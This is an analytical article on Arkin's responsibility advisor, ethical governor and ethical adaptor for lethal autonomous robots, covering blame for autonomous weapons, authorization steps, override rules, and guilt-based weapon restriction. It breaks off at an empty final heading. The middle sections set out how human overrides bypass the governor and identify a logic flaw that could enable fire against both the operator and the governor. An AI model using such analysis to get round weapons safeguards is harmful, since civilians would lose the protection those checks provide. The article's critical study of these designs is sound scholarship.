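# Arkin's responsibility advisor for lethal autonomous robots

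## Responsibility for autonomous weapons and Arkin's proposal, 2004 to 2008

The responsibility advisor is a software component for armed robots that can fire without a human approving each attack. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), designed it between 2007 and 2009 and built a partial prototype with Alan Wagner and Brittany Duncan. Before a mission, it shows the operator the robot's orders and withholds authorization until the operator accepts responsibility by name. It also requires anyone who overrides the robot's ethical limits to accept responsibility.

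Arkin was responding to the philosophical argument that when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, there may be no one it would be fair to blame.

### Autonomy and the laws of war

In their 2009 report on the advisor, *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan distinguish two kinds of armed robot. A robot acting as an extension of a soldier stays under a human's direct authority, especially when it uses lethal force. An autonomous robot receives its mission from a human but makes its own decisions within that mission, including the decision to fire. This definition is based on who authorizes the shot and does not require the machine to have a mind, free will or goals of its own.

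The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the international rules on conduct in armed conflict, including the Geneva Conventions. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its personnel may use force in a given mission. They can be stricter than the law but cannot permit what the law forbids.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition truck parked beside a school. Discrimination is the duty to distinguish legitimate targets, such as the truck, from illegitimate ones, such as the school. Proportionality forbids the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Military necessity allows only the force required for a legitimate military purpose, so it rules out bombing the truck again if it has already burned out. An attack can meet all three requirements and still kill civilians whose deaths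 the commander foresaw but did not intend.

### Machines that nobody fully controls

In 2004, Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel's computing centre, raised the worry about blame for learning machines in general, not just weapons, in *The responsibility gap*. His examples included lifts and robot dogs. He started from the premise that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. Ordinary machines fit this condition well because the manual describes how they will behave, and an operator who uses them as described takes over both control and responsibility. If a machine departs from its specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Some accidents are nobody's fault. A NASA technician who steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20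 minutes to arrive, is not to blame if it falls into a hole, and society absorbs the loss.

Matthias then supposed that the vehicle learns. It stores images of the ground it has crossed, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses this information to pick its route. Again it falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the data behind the vehicle's choice did not exist until it reached Mars. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for this growing class of cases, in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to assume responsibility for them. He did not think society could realistically give up such machines. In 2023 he told The Irish Times that the gap still had no accepted solution.

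The responsibility gap is wider for some kinds of program than for others, and Arkin's reply depends on this difference. A symbolic system holds its knowledge as explicit facts and rules, which a person can read and correct. A neural network spreads what it has learned over many numerical weights, so people can only infer its contents by testing its behavior. With reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, the machine may keep changing while in use, and it has to make mistakes to improve. Matthias saw no great problem with symbolic systems, and his argument applies mainly to neural networks and reinforcement learning.

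### Sparrow's case against killer robots

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, brought the question to war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft under the control of an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. There was no targeting error and no confusion in its orders. The machine had reasons, perhaps a calculation that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asked whom to put on trial, and his answer amounts to the following argument:

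1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. If the nature of a weapon typically makes this impossible, using the weapon is unethical.
3. The programmers cannot fairly bear responsibility for what a truly autonomous weapon chooses to do.
4. Neither can the commanding officer.
5. Neither can the machine.
6. There is no other candidate (a premise that Sparrow leaves unstated).
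7. Using such weapons in war is therefore unethical.

Sparrow defended the first premise by appealing to respect. He argued that killing people without anyone being answerable treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are owed an account of who decided and why. He added a practical reason, that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifiable culprits. He allowed for freak accidents, since the second premise concerns what is typical of a weapon.

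Programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target, the buyer takes on the risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compared blaming the programmers for these choices to blaming parents for what their grown children do.

The military prefers to hold the officer who deploys the weapon responsible, just as an artillery commander accepts that shells may land off target and is responsible when they do. Sparrow accepted this comparison for weapons that are merely unreliable. He rejected it for weapons that choose their own targets, because the officer's orders then influence the outcome without determining it. The more autonomous the weapon, he argued, the greater the risk of punishing someone for a decision that was not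 theirs. This rejection is the most contestable step in his argument. Sparrow conceded that the sense in which the machine "could" do otherwise remains somewhat mysterious, and an officer who launches a weapon knowing that it is unpredictable still has full control over the decision to launch it.

Sparrow held that a machine can be responsible only if it can be punished, and that punishment requires the kind of suffering that moves other people. One could dock a robot's wages or scrap it, but it is hard to see how either would make it suffer. A robot that could suffer would be a moral person, and its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending robots in soldiers' place.

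Sparrow likened the result to the use of child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not control them but too immature to be held responsible for what they do. Either no one is held responsible for the victims' deaths, or an officer takes the blame unfairly. He granted that requiring a human to approve each use of lethal force would avoid the problem for a while, but he expected this not to last, because combat is getting too fast for human decisions and an enemy can jam the radio link.

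### Arkin's reply

Arkin shared that expectation and agreed that someone must be responsible. Unlike Sparrow, he and his colleagues claimed that assigning responsibility can work if people accept it deliberately and openly, at every step of deployment, through the responsibility advisor.

Arkin's group briefly pointed out that cruise missiles and the Phalanx ship-defense gun already use force with some autonomy, and that few people call them unethical. This does little to rebut Sparrow, who had said that such weapons raise no new ethical question. The two sides disagree more sharply over anti-personnel mines. Arkin's group thought mines were wrong because they fail to discriminate, while Sparrow thought they were wrong partly because nobody decides who dies.

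The better argument is that the robot's ethical limits are explicit rules, so people can inspect its criteria for permissible force, and responsibility returns to those who designed, deployed and commanded it. To answer Matthias, Arkin's group relied on his own concession about symbolic systems and kept neural networks and similar learning methods out of the ethical components. One component, the ethical adaptor, may change the rules based on experience, but no learned change takes effect during a mission, and the operator must be shown each change, with an explanation, before the next mission. Arkin's group let only humans who accept responsibility set the rules aside in an emergency. Perri 6, a British social scientist who raised the problem of blame in 2001, had assumed that the robot might do so itself.

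Much of this reply depends on considering a different machine. Sparrow's bomber forms its own values and acts on them, whereas Arkin's robot applies rules that someone else wrote. The third and fourth premises look much weaker for such a robot. That still leaves cases in which the rules were incomplete or the robot misapplied them, which the advisor's designers also meant it to cover. In these cases, an operator may have read every rule and still have had no way to foresee the failure. The advisor can establish that the operator agreed to answer for it, but Sparrow's question of whether holding them to the agreement is fair remains open. Arkin's group wrote that it would be naive to expect the advisor to solve every problem of responsibility.

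### Robots that behave better than soldiers

The advisor was part of a larger ambition. In November 2008 Arkin told the New York Times that his research hypothesis was that intelligent robots could behave more ethically in battle than humans currently can. The publisher of his 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, reprints the remark on the book's page. Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives six reasons for the hypothesis. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It may come to have better sensors than people do. It can lack anger and fear. It need not force new information to fit existing expectations, as stressed humans do. It can combine information from more sources faster, and it can monitor the soldiers around it and report their violations.

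Arkin contrasted these hopes with a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, and 17% thought that troops should treat every noncombatant as an insurgent. Only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines agreed that they would turn in a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. These figures establish that soldiers fall well short of the law, but there was no robot whose conduct anyone could measure for comparison. Arkin's list of "daunting problems remaining" included recognizing combatants reliably and making responsibility for the robot's deployment clear to everyone concerned.

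### The Army project and its survey on blame

The US Army Research Office paid for the work, which began in July 2006 and ran for three years. In the final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) gives two aims: to find out what people think of lethal autonomous robots, and to build an ethical code into a robot's controller.

For the first aim, Lilia Moshkina and Arkin ran an online survey that closed in October 2007. They advertised it in robotics newsletters, at conferences, on discussion groups and through press articles. They also wrote to 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, of whom 13 replied. Moshkina and Arkin report 517 responses in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, of which 430 were complete enough to use. Of these 430 respondents, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking, with some overlap, and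 116 had none of the three. Respondents chose to take part, and 89% were men, so the percentages describe only this group.

In one set of questions, respondents rated how responsible each party is for a lethal error in war, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very significantly". They did this for each kind of combatant in turn. The table shows the share who chose one of the top two ratings.

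| Party | Error by a human soldier | Error by a robot under a soldier's control | Error by an autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soldier | 86% | 89% | not asked |
| Higher-level military authorities | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Politicians | 44% | 48% | 58% |
| Robot designer | not asked | 40% | 71% |
| The robot itself | not asked | 18% | 41% |

The final report rounds the last figure to 40%. Just as many respondents, 41%, thought the autonomous robot "not at all" responsible, so the group was evenly split on Sparrow's fifth premise. When the soldier was no longer involved, respondents placed more blame on the designer, up by 31 percentage points, and on the higher command.

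This evidence about where people put blame does not address whether they can fairly put it there, which is the subject of Sparrow's argument. In the questionnaire's autonomous case, Moshkina and Arkin also removed the controlling soldier without adding a field operator, so nobody rated the person whom the advisor would prompt to accept responsibility.

### The architecture around the advisor

The project's second aim led to a design with four ethical components. The ethical governor checks each lethal action the robot proposes and blocks those that fail. Ethical behavioral control is meant to shape the robot's behaviors so that it does not propose unethical actions. The ethical adaptor restricts the robot's weapons after harm worse than predicted, and the responsibility advisor deals with the people in charge. All four rely on a shared set of constraints, made up of prohibitions, which forbid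 lethal force in stated conditions, and obligations, which require it. Long-term memory holds the prohibitions that last from mission to mission, chiefly those drawn from the laws of war, which operators learn in training. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, including every obligation, and the operator must review these before launch. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does, so it must not fire on a lawful target that its orders do not cover. Arkin and colleagues thought permission alone could conceivably be enough, but they required an obligation because every shot then follows from a written instruction that a particular person has read and accepted, which helps in assigning responsibility.

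## Accepting responsibility before a mission: the 2009 prototype

Arkin and colleagues wanted the advisor to make clear who is responsible in two kinds of failure. In one, the robot acts unethically because an operator or commander overrode its limits. In the other, nobody intended the unethical act. It happened because the constraints had a gap or mistake, or because either the operator or the robot's software applied them wrongly. It is obvious who is responsible for an override, but the unintended failure is closer to what worried Sparrow and Matthias.

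Arkin's group took a principle from the philosopher Michael Walzer: if there are recognizable war crimes, there must be recognizable criminals. They then asked how a robot's obedience affects blame. At the Nuremberg trials, following orders excused a soldier only if he believed that the action was morally and legally permissible and that it was the only morally reasonable one available. The group thought an ethical robot could meet both conditions fairly easily, because people can inspect the rules that serve as its beliefs. They thought the blame would then fall on those who gave it the rules. This conclusion does not depend on calling stored rules "beliefs", which is a stretch.

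### Four levels of acceptance

People accept responsibility at four levels in the design:

1. They authorize the robot for a particular mission.
2. They accept responsibility for any override.
3. They write the constraints and translate them into a form that a machine can use. The author of the rules of engagement and the translator are each responsible for their own part.
4. They verify that only military personnel are in charge of the system.

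Arkin's group pointed out that badly worded or badly explained rules of engagement have already contributed to needless deaths of soldiers and to violations of the laws of war. Careful writing and translation matter even more for a robot, because it applies a rule as it stands, whereas a soldier may notice that an order makes no sense. The group therefore called for testing such a system before fielding it, and required the developer who adds a constraint to take responsibility for its wording and ethics.

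*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) lists the fields that make up a constraint, including its type, its origin in the laws of war or the rules of engagement, a full description and a logical form. No field names the person who wrote or translated the constraint. An investigator could trace a faulty constraint to a treaty or an order but would need other records to find that person.

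The rule about military personnel has a legal basis. Klein explains in *The Problematic Nexus* that civilians who launch weapons would probably count as illegal combatants. A court could try them for their actions in the war, and they would lack the protections of prisoners of war. Klein, a US Navy officer writing in 2003, was responding to Defense Department officials who preferred civilian operators because they cost less to train.

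### What the operator must do before launch

Most of the authorization procedure concerns the mission's obligations. The operator must read each one, understand its justification and acknowledge it. The accompanying text has to explain how the mission establishes military necessity, how the robot identifies targets, and how it works out a proportionate response. If the order were to destroy supply trucks in a valley, the operator would need to know why the trucks matter, how the robot tells them from a farmer's truck, and how much force it will use.

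In the interface, the operator first confirms that they have had the proper training and understand the prohibitions in force, and the system checks the date of the training. If the lasting prohibitions have changed since then, the operator must acknowledge in writing that they understand the consequences. The interface then lists the obligations, each with its own checkbox, and the operator can open as many layers of explanation as they want.

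The system then retrieves similar past missions by humans or robots, and expert ethicists' judgments of how acceptable each one was. It may need extra details, such as the new mission's location and type, to find good matches. Before the final authorization, the operator must acknowledge that they have read and considered these judgments. Arkin's group described them as a second or third opinion that could keep people from repeating old mistakes. They are also the part of the procedure most likely to give an operator a reason to refuse, since the rest mainly explains the orders.

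### Deciding before launch or during the attack

Klein had a different way of keeping someone accountable. He considered an incident of April 2002, in which American F-16 pilots allegedly bombed Canadian troops in Afghanistan, and asked who would have been to blame if the aircraft had been autonomous. It might have been the programmers, the squadron's commanding officer or the more senior commander who authorized the aircraft's use. His solution was to put humans back into the process. Arkin and colleagues credit him with three methods:

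- In "kill box" operations, planners mark out an area in which the aircraft may attack after someone has identified the target and authorized the release of weapons.
- Someone finds and identifies the target before the aircraft arrives, then sends it the location and a "clear to fire" message.
- In "command by negation", a human overseer watches the automated targeting and steps in if it goes wrong.

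Klein treats the kill box as the general scheme and the other two methods as ways of running it. A forward air controller clears each target when friendly and enemy troops are close together, and staff at a control station supervise when the troops are farther apart.

In Arkin's design, people confirm the kill box as a constraint before the mission and specify the targets, or classes of target. During the mission, the robot itself must confirm that what it has found fits the description before it may fire. People therefore make their main decision before launch rather than at the moment of attack.

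An advantage of this is that it leaves a written rule anyone can examine afterwards. But unlike Klein's air controller, who knows which target he cleared, Arkin's operator has accepted a description that the robot will later match to people and vehicles the operator may never see. A wrong match is the kind of unintended failure the advisor is supposed to cover. Operators can stop the robot from the console, but only if they notice the mistake in time.

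### The five-step prototype

The group built part of the design into MissionLab, Georgia Tech's software for planning robot missions and running them in simulation or on real machines. The advisor acts as a gatekeeper there, and the user has to get through five steps:

1. The user enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training. The advisor sends these details for verification to a separate server, which stands in for the US military's Global Information Grid.
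2. The user chooses a mission from a library. The designers assumed that the user's commander had already screened every mission in it. The user can compare missions, read their summaries and histories, and rehearse them in simulation.
3. The advisor displays the obligations in plain text, one at a time. The user clicks a "next" box to confirm being aware of and familiar with each one. The following screen presents related cases from the news, with a summary, a detailed description, the relevant laws of war and a relevance rating.
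4. The advisor goes through the prohibitions in the same way, but only those that are new or different since the user's training.
5. The advisor tells the user that they have authorization, and the user types their name to accept responsibility for the conduct of the mission.

The advisor then passes the constraints to the ethical governor.

Arkin and colleagues described the advisor as "partially implemented". The biggest gap was the lack of ethicists' judgments on comparable missions, which the design called for. The prototype used news stories instead, which could alert a user to what had gone wrong elsewhere but did not include experts' views on whether such a mission was acceptable. The user also saw these related cases only after accepting an obligation, so they could affect the final authorization but not the acceptance they were supposed to inform.

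Clicking "next" is also weaker evidence of acceptance than ticking the checkbox in the design, since people click "next" to move past any screen. Critics would later object that clicking is not the same as understanding. The design was supposed to inform both commanders and operators of their responsibilities and obtain their acceptance, but the prototype asks for only one user's name. That user accepts responsibility for a mission that someone else approved, and none of the five steps records the approver's acceptance.

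### The feasibility test

The group tested whether the advisor told users about all of a mission's obligations and prohibitions. One experimenter played a naive user who tried to log on and carry out a mission in two scenarios, both based on real events.

The group called the first scenario "Taliban Muster in Cemetery". According to CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*, the US military admitted that it had considered bombing a gathering of more than 100 Taliban insurgents in southern Afghanistan. NBC News, which had published a July 2006 photograph of the gathering, counted 190 men and reported that officers had wanted to fire missiles from a Predator drone. The military concluded that the men were in a cemetery, probably at a funeral for fighters killed nearby earlier that day, and decided not to strike "at that specific location and time". For this scenario, the advisor showed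 the user an obligation to fire on the targets but a prohibition on firing at targets near cultural property. Arkin and colleagues judged this output against the military's actual decision and counted it as a success.

That standard is open to question because the military gave no reason for holding back. NBC's sources attributed the decision to the rules of engagement, while Arkin's group attributed it to the laws of war. CBS News also reported that defense officials had repeatedly refused to promise that they would always avoid such sites. In addition, if the prototype displays only prohibitions that have changed since training, as its designers describe, an operator with up-to-date training would not have seen the long-standing protection of cultural property. The group does not report what training date the experimenter entered.

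The second scenario came from a gun-camera video known as "Apache Rules the Night". The Irish Times' *Video shows killing of 3 Iraqis by US helicopter* places it near Baghdad on 1 December 2003. Fisk (2004) describes the footage in *Pictures of wounded men being shot censored by TV*. A man takes a tube-shaped object from a pick-up, runs into a field and drops it. The helicopter pilot kills a man in the field and then a tractor driver, and opens fire on a large truck. A third man, badly wounded, crawls out from under the burning truck. The pilot reports this, an officer tells him to hit both the truck and the man, and he does. Killing a wounded man in this way is a war crime under the Geneva Conventions.

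Here the advisor told the user about their obligations regarding prisoners of war and the laws of war. The advice was meant for any similar mission flown by an unmanned aircraft, and Arkin's group hoped it would prevent a repetition. The group described the men as insurgents planting a roadside bomb, but Fisk wrote that the film does not prove they were handling weapons. If they were civilians, the first two killings were a failure of discrimination, and a reminder about prisoners would not have prevented them.

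In the test, the prototype retrieved relevant rules for two missions whose ethical problem the designers already knew. The test could not show whether the advisor would find the right rules for an unfamiliar mission, or whether a real operator would read them, understand them or act differently because of them. The experimenter made no battlefield decisions, and the test did not include a comparison group without the advisor.

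The choice of cases also makes it unclear how much advice could help. In Afghanistan the soldiers held their fire without an advisor. In Iraq the decision to kill the wounded man came during the attack, on an officer's order, long after any briefing would have ended. An autonomous aircraft in the same position would have had to recognize that its target was now wounded and protected. Arkin's *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2014) still listed this as an open research question.

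### The missing experiments

At the end of their 2009 report, Arkin and colleagues wrote that experiments were under way on how the advisor affects users' decisions. They planned to test whether people who used it obeyed the laws of war and the rules of engagement more closely than people who did not. The group appears never to have published the results, which are the evidence most needed to judge whether the advisor works.

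In his final report to the Army, in September 2009, Arkin wrote only that the group had prototyped and demonstrated the advisor, and linked to a demonstration video. The Mobile Robot Lab's web page for the project, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment (ARO)*, lists the original paper on the advisor but no later user study. When Arkin and colleagues reviewed their work on robot ethics, they gave results for the governor and the adaptor but mentioned the advisor only as previous research. Arkin's 2014 list of open questions includes systems that remind soldiers, in real time, of the consequences of their actions.

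A later experiment by another group shows how such a study might work, and why nobody should assume a positive result. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 Australian officer cadets in 2024. Each cadet played a gunner protecting a patrol and watched 12 short clips of an approaching stranger, who might be carrying a weapon or only a phone or camera. The cadets had orders to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent, so every clip had a lawful answer. Some clips had labels like those produced by object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

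The labels, right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference to how often the cadets chose lawfully. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on what they saw, perhaps because the instructions had warned them that labels could be mistaken. The result does not carry over directly to the advisor, because the labels identified objects without giving legal or ethical advice and appeared during the decision instead of before the mission. The same method would be well suited to testing the advisor, though. Half the participants could go through the five steps before watching the clips, and researchers could compare how often each half fired unlawfully.

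## Overrides and the links to the ethical governor and ethical adaptor, 2009 to 2012

The ethical governor receives the mission's constraints from the advisor and applies them to every attack the robot proposes. Its decision procedure is a loop that runs only while someone has authorized the robot to use lethal force, military necessity exists, and someone has assumed responsibility by accepting the mission. If nobody has accepted responsibility, the robot may not fire even when ordered to.

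In Arkin and colleagues' published algorithm, this condition is just the words "responsibility assumed". It is either true or false, so the governor has no information about who accepted the mission or how well they understood it. Any record of that has to come from the advisor.

### The governor's decision loop

Each time the robot's ordinary control software proposes an attack, the governor turns data from the sensors, the mission orders and outside intelligence into short logical statements, such as "the target is within the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It then makes four checks in order:

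1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty? People set the required level of certainty before the mission.
2. Does any prohibition apply? If so, the robot must not fire.
3. Does at least one obligation apply? If not, the robot must not fire.
4. Can the robot attack proportionately? The governor searches through the available weapons and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with as little harm to civilians and their property as possible. If it finds no acceptable one, the robot must not fire.

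When a prohibition blocks an attack, the governor reports this to the operator and to the robot's planning software, which can look for another way to carry out the mission. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot should instead call friendly forces to take a prisoner. That instruction would cover the wounded man in the gun-camera video from Iraq, if the robot recognized his condition. Accurate identification was beyond the state of the art in most situations, but Arkin's group assumed it would become possible.

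Because the prohibitions come before the proportionality check, a target's military value can never justify breaking one. Value does count in the proportionality check. In the prototype, each target had a military necessity from 1 to 5. The governor allowed no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. The group made up these limits for the demonstration.

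In one simulation, a drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi nearby. The governor rejected positions from which a 500-pound guided bomb would damage either building. It chose a position that spared both but could kill the people in the taxi. Whoever sets the necessity level and the required certainty therefore helps decide whether bystanders die. The advisor's five-step authorization has no separate step for the user to confirm either number.

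### The cemetery simulation

The group also ran the governor on a case they had used to test the advisor, the Taliban gathering in a cemetery. The simulated drone's control software proposed attacking every enemy target it identified, so only the governor could prevent an attack on the funeral.

The governor's evidence was that the drone had identified the target, that the target was a gathering of enemy soldiers inside the kill zone, and that it was close to a cultural landmark. One of the stored prohibitions applies whenever two statements are both true:

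TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

Both were true, so the loop stopped at the second check and never reached the obligations. The governor suppressed the attack by sending a signal to the software gate between the control software and the weapons. It also reported which constraint had blocked the attack so that the human commander could be informed. The simulation showed that the rules work when the system has the correct facts, but it did not test whether a real drone could recognize a cemetery or tell a fighter from a civilian mourner.

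The advisor displays a plain-text description of each constraint for the operator to accept, but the governor reasons from the constraint's logical form, not the description. The two therefore need to match, but in the published example they differ slightly. The full description forbids attacks on cultural property itself, while the logical form forbids attacks on any identified target near it. An operator who relied on the full description might not realize that the robot will refuse to fire on a tank parked beside a mosque.

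### Who may override the governor, and when

Arkin's group based the rules for overrides on Walzer, who distinguished four ways of treating the laws of war when obeying them has bad consequences. People may ignore the laws because breaking them seems useful, let them erode because their cause seems urgent, obey them no matter what happens, or override them only when facing an imminent catastrophe. The group wanted the robot to always obey the laws and allowed only humans to override them in such a catastrophe. Walzer held that the victims' rights still stand when someone overrides the laws, so whoever does it must bear the guilt.

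When an override enables fire, the robot becomes an extension of the soldier rather than an autonomous system, and the people who issued the override must accept all responsibility for what follows. Under the rules that Arkin and colleagues proposed, two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must authorize the override with separate coded messages. The advisor checks that both messages have been sent, that they arrived in the required order, and that neither came from the platform that launches the robot.

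The system must also show the operator every prohibition the attack may violate, with an explanation and any expert opinion on similar cases. Operators can ask for more detail, down to the relevant laws of war, and must check off each violation to show they understand it. Once the override takes effect, the system logs it and immediately notifies higher authorities, military lawyers and international authorities. The group hoped that knowing this would make operators think harder before acting.

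The system continues to check the constraints after the override. If the operator is about to violate one by firing, the system displays a warning, and the operator must pull the trigger a second time to confirm. The system can also warn that no obligation requires the attack. This objection is less serious, because an attack that goes beyond the robot's orders is not necessarily a war crime.

These rules make a hasty override difficult, but they do not test whether there is a catastrophe. They require two people to agree, but both could agree to commit a war crime. The pilot in the Iraq video already had an officer's order, so a two-person rule might have changed nothing. Immediate notice to lawyers might have deterred the pilot and the officer, but it would have arrived too late for anyone to intervene.

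Arkin's group generally recommended against the override that enables fire, and wrote that "it may be wise to omit it entirely from the design". Without it, the system could err only by failing to shoot. Omitting it would also fit better with their position that a robot must refuse an unethical order, since a refusal means less if two officers can reverse it. In Arkin's summary of the project's survey, 59% of participants thought that an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. But without the override, nobody could correct a governor that wrongly blocks fire, for example because an old map shows an ammunition depot as a hospital.

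### The permission-to-fire formula

Stopping an attack is much easier. One operator can do it instantly from the console, for any reason, without first reading an explanation, although the interface shows which obligations the operator is setting aside.

Both kinds of override act on permission-to-fire, the true-or-false variable that enables or disables the weapons. Its final value is the exclusive-or of the governor's setting and the override, so it is true when exactly one of the two is true.

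| Governor's setting | Override | Final permission-to-fire | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | False | The robot does not fire |
| False | True | True | People enable fire against the governor's setting |
| True | False | True | The robot may fire, as its orders require |
| True | True | False | The operator stops the attack |

In effect, an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. The table therefore implies a danger that Arkin's group does not discuss. Suppose the governor permits an attack on a truck, and the operator presses stop because something looks wrong. The system is now in the fourth row, with the weapons disabled. The truck then drives up to a hospital, and the governor changes its setting to false. If the operator's override is still set, the system moves to the second row and the weapons are enabled, even though the operator has ordered a stop and the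 governor has forbidden the attack.

Whether this could happen depends on how long an override lasts, which the group did not specify. The two-person rule would prevent it if the software enforced the rule every time the second row came up, but not if it enforced the rule only when someone first issued the override. The safeguard therefore has to come from outside the formula. The software could cancel the override whenever the governor's setting changes, or it could store "stop" and "enable fire" as separate commands and always give priority to "stop".

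The group also let operators remove individual constraints, which is a narrower override than reversing permission-to-fire. If two prohibitions block an attack and the operator removes one, the other still blocks it. If the operator removes both, the governor would still require an obligation. Reversing permission-to-fire bypasses all of these checks. Removing single constraints would leave a more precise record of what someone took responsibility for, but the group did not explain how the two methods work together.

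### How the adaptor responds to unexpected harm

An attack can pass all of the governor's checks and still kill people whom the robot did not expect to harm. The ethical adaptor is meant for such cases. It keeps a running value that its designers named guilt, and restricts the robot's weapons as the value rises. The designers stressed that the robot does not feel anything. Arkin writes in *Moral Emotions for Robots* that the adaptor's purpose is to make the harmful event less likely to recur.

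Guilt can rise because operators or other friendly personnel criticize the robot's conduct, or because of the robot's own assessment after an attack. For this assessment, the adaptor compares the governor's pre-attack estimate of collateral damage with the damage that the robot's sensors, ground commanders and other sources report afterwards. It compares noncombatant casualties, friendly casualties and damage to civilian property separately. Guilt rises if the actual damage of any type exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin.

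The comparison therefore measures the difference between actual and predicted harm. If the governor predicts ten civilian deaths, rates them as proportionate, and ten civilians die, the comparison adds no guilt. This makes sense if the original judgment of proportionality was sound, but the adaptor will not detect an unsound judgment unless a person complains.

To calculate how much guilt to add, Arkin and colleagues adapted a formula from the psychologists Smits and De Boeck. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

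guilt = a × (β − θ)

Here β is the seriousness of the event, θ is a threshold set for each robot at the start of the mission, and a is a scaling factor between 0 and 1 that falls as the mission becomes more important. The adaptor calculates β as a weighted sum of four kinds of harm, plus a term based on input from the operator. Smits and De Boeck's formula gives the probability that a person will feel guilty, but Arkin's group used it to calculate an amount of guilt. Evidence that the original formula describes people well would therefore not show that the new version gives sensible amounts.

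Weapons with similar destructive power form a class, and each class has its own guilt threshold. The most destructive classes have the lowest thresholds, so the robot loses the use of its large bombs first and must continue with smaller weapons. When guilt reaches the maximum, the adaptor switches off every weapon until people have reviewed the robot's performance after the mission. The robot can stay in the field for work such as reconnaissance. Guilt never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor.

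Smaller weapons limit the damage from a badly judged blast. They help less if the robot has mistaken civilians for soldiers, since it may make the same mistake with a smaller weapon.

### A worked example

The group demonstrated the adaptor with a simulated unmanned helicopter that carried guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. The maximum guilt was 100. The helicopter predicted no civilian deaths and no excessive damage to buildings, and bombed an enemy unit. Ground forces then found that two noncombatants had died, and the helicopter detected severe damage to a nearby civilian building. The adaptor counted both the casualties and the building damage as one level worse than predicted.

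| Type of harm | Weight | Amount | Weight × amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite | 0 | 0 |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what military necessity allows | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what military necessity allows | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The total is 77. The mission was of medium importance, with a scaling factor of 0.75, and the published calculation includes no threshold or operator term:

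0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

This was enough to switch off the guided bombs. The helicopter attacked its next target with Hellfire missiles and again killed more noncombatants than predicted. The guilt level reached its maximum, and the adaptor switched off all the weapons.

The same harm would have added 77 points on a mission of low military necessity, where the factor is 1, and 38.5 points on one of high necessity, where it is 0.5. Two such attacks would put the robot past the maximum at low or medium necessity, but three would be needed at high necessity. The designers intended this leniency for important missions. However, the two heaviest weights in the example already apply only to harm beyond what the target's military necessity allows, so the scaling factor discounts that excess harm a second time.

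The numbers were all arbitrary placeholders, as the group said repeatedly, but they show how much depends on who chooses them. A single friendly casualty would disable every weapon, while each noncombatant death would add at most one point, apart from the penalty for a wrong prediction. (Zero times infinity is undefined in ordinary arithmetic, so real software would need a separate rule for friendly casualties.) If a second attack was again one level worse than predicted and did no excess damage to buildings, it would have to kill seven noncombatants to bring guilt to 100. The group suggested that designers could set the values through simulation or a future learning method, but neither would settle how many points a civilian's death should be worth.

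### From one mission to the next

People can override the adaptor as well as the governor. Operators may restore the robot's weapons if they explicitly accept responsibility and submit to an external review. In the demonstration, an operator could start such an override from the interface. In describing the adaptor, the group does not say whether a second person must agree. Restoring the weapons allows the robot to fire, so the two-person rule the group had proposed for the governor would seem to apply here too.

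The adaptor was meant to connect back to the advisor through the review after the mission. This review would examine what had caused the guilt and could add new prohibitions to the robot's constraints. The advisor would have to explain these changes before the next mission, and the prototype's fourth step, which covers new prohibitions, was a suitable place to do so.

Responsibility is less clear for a prohibition that the software had derived from experience. The group held developers responsible for the constraints they add, but a learned constraint may have no human author. The design limits the danger because two people must authorize any change to the lasting prohibitions, and a new prohibition can only stop the robot from firing. But a bad prohibition could still leave soldiers or civilians without protection that the robot was supposed to provide.

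The group had not built this part when it reviewed its work in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, first published in 2012. The adaptor could disarm a simulated robot during a mission, but it could not yet turn what had gone wrong into a rule for the advisor to present before the next mission.

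## Objections, replies and later rules, 2010 to 2026

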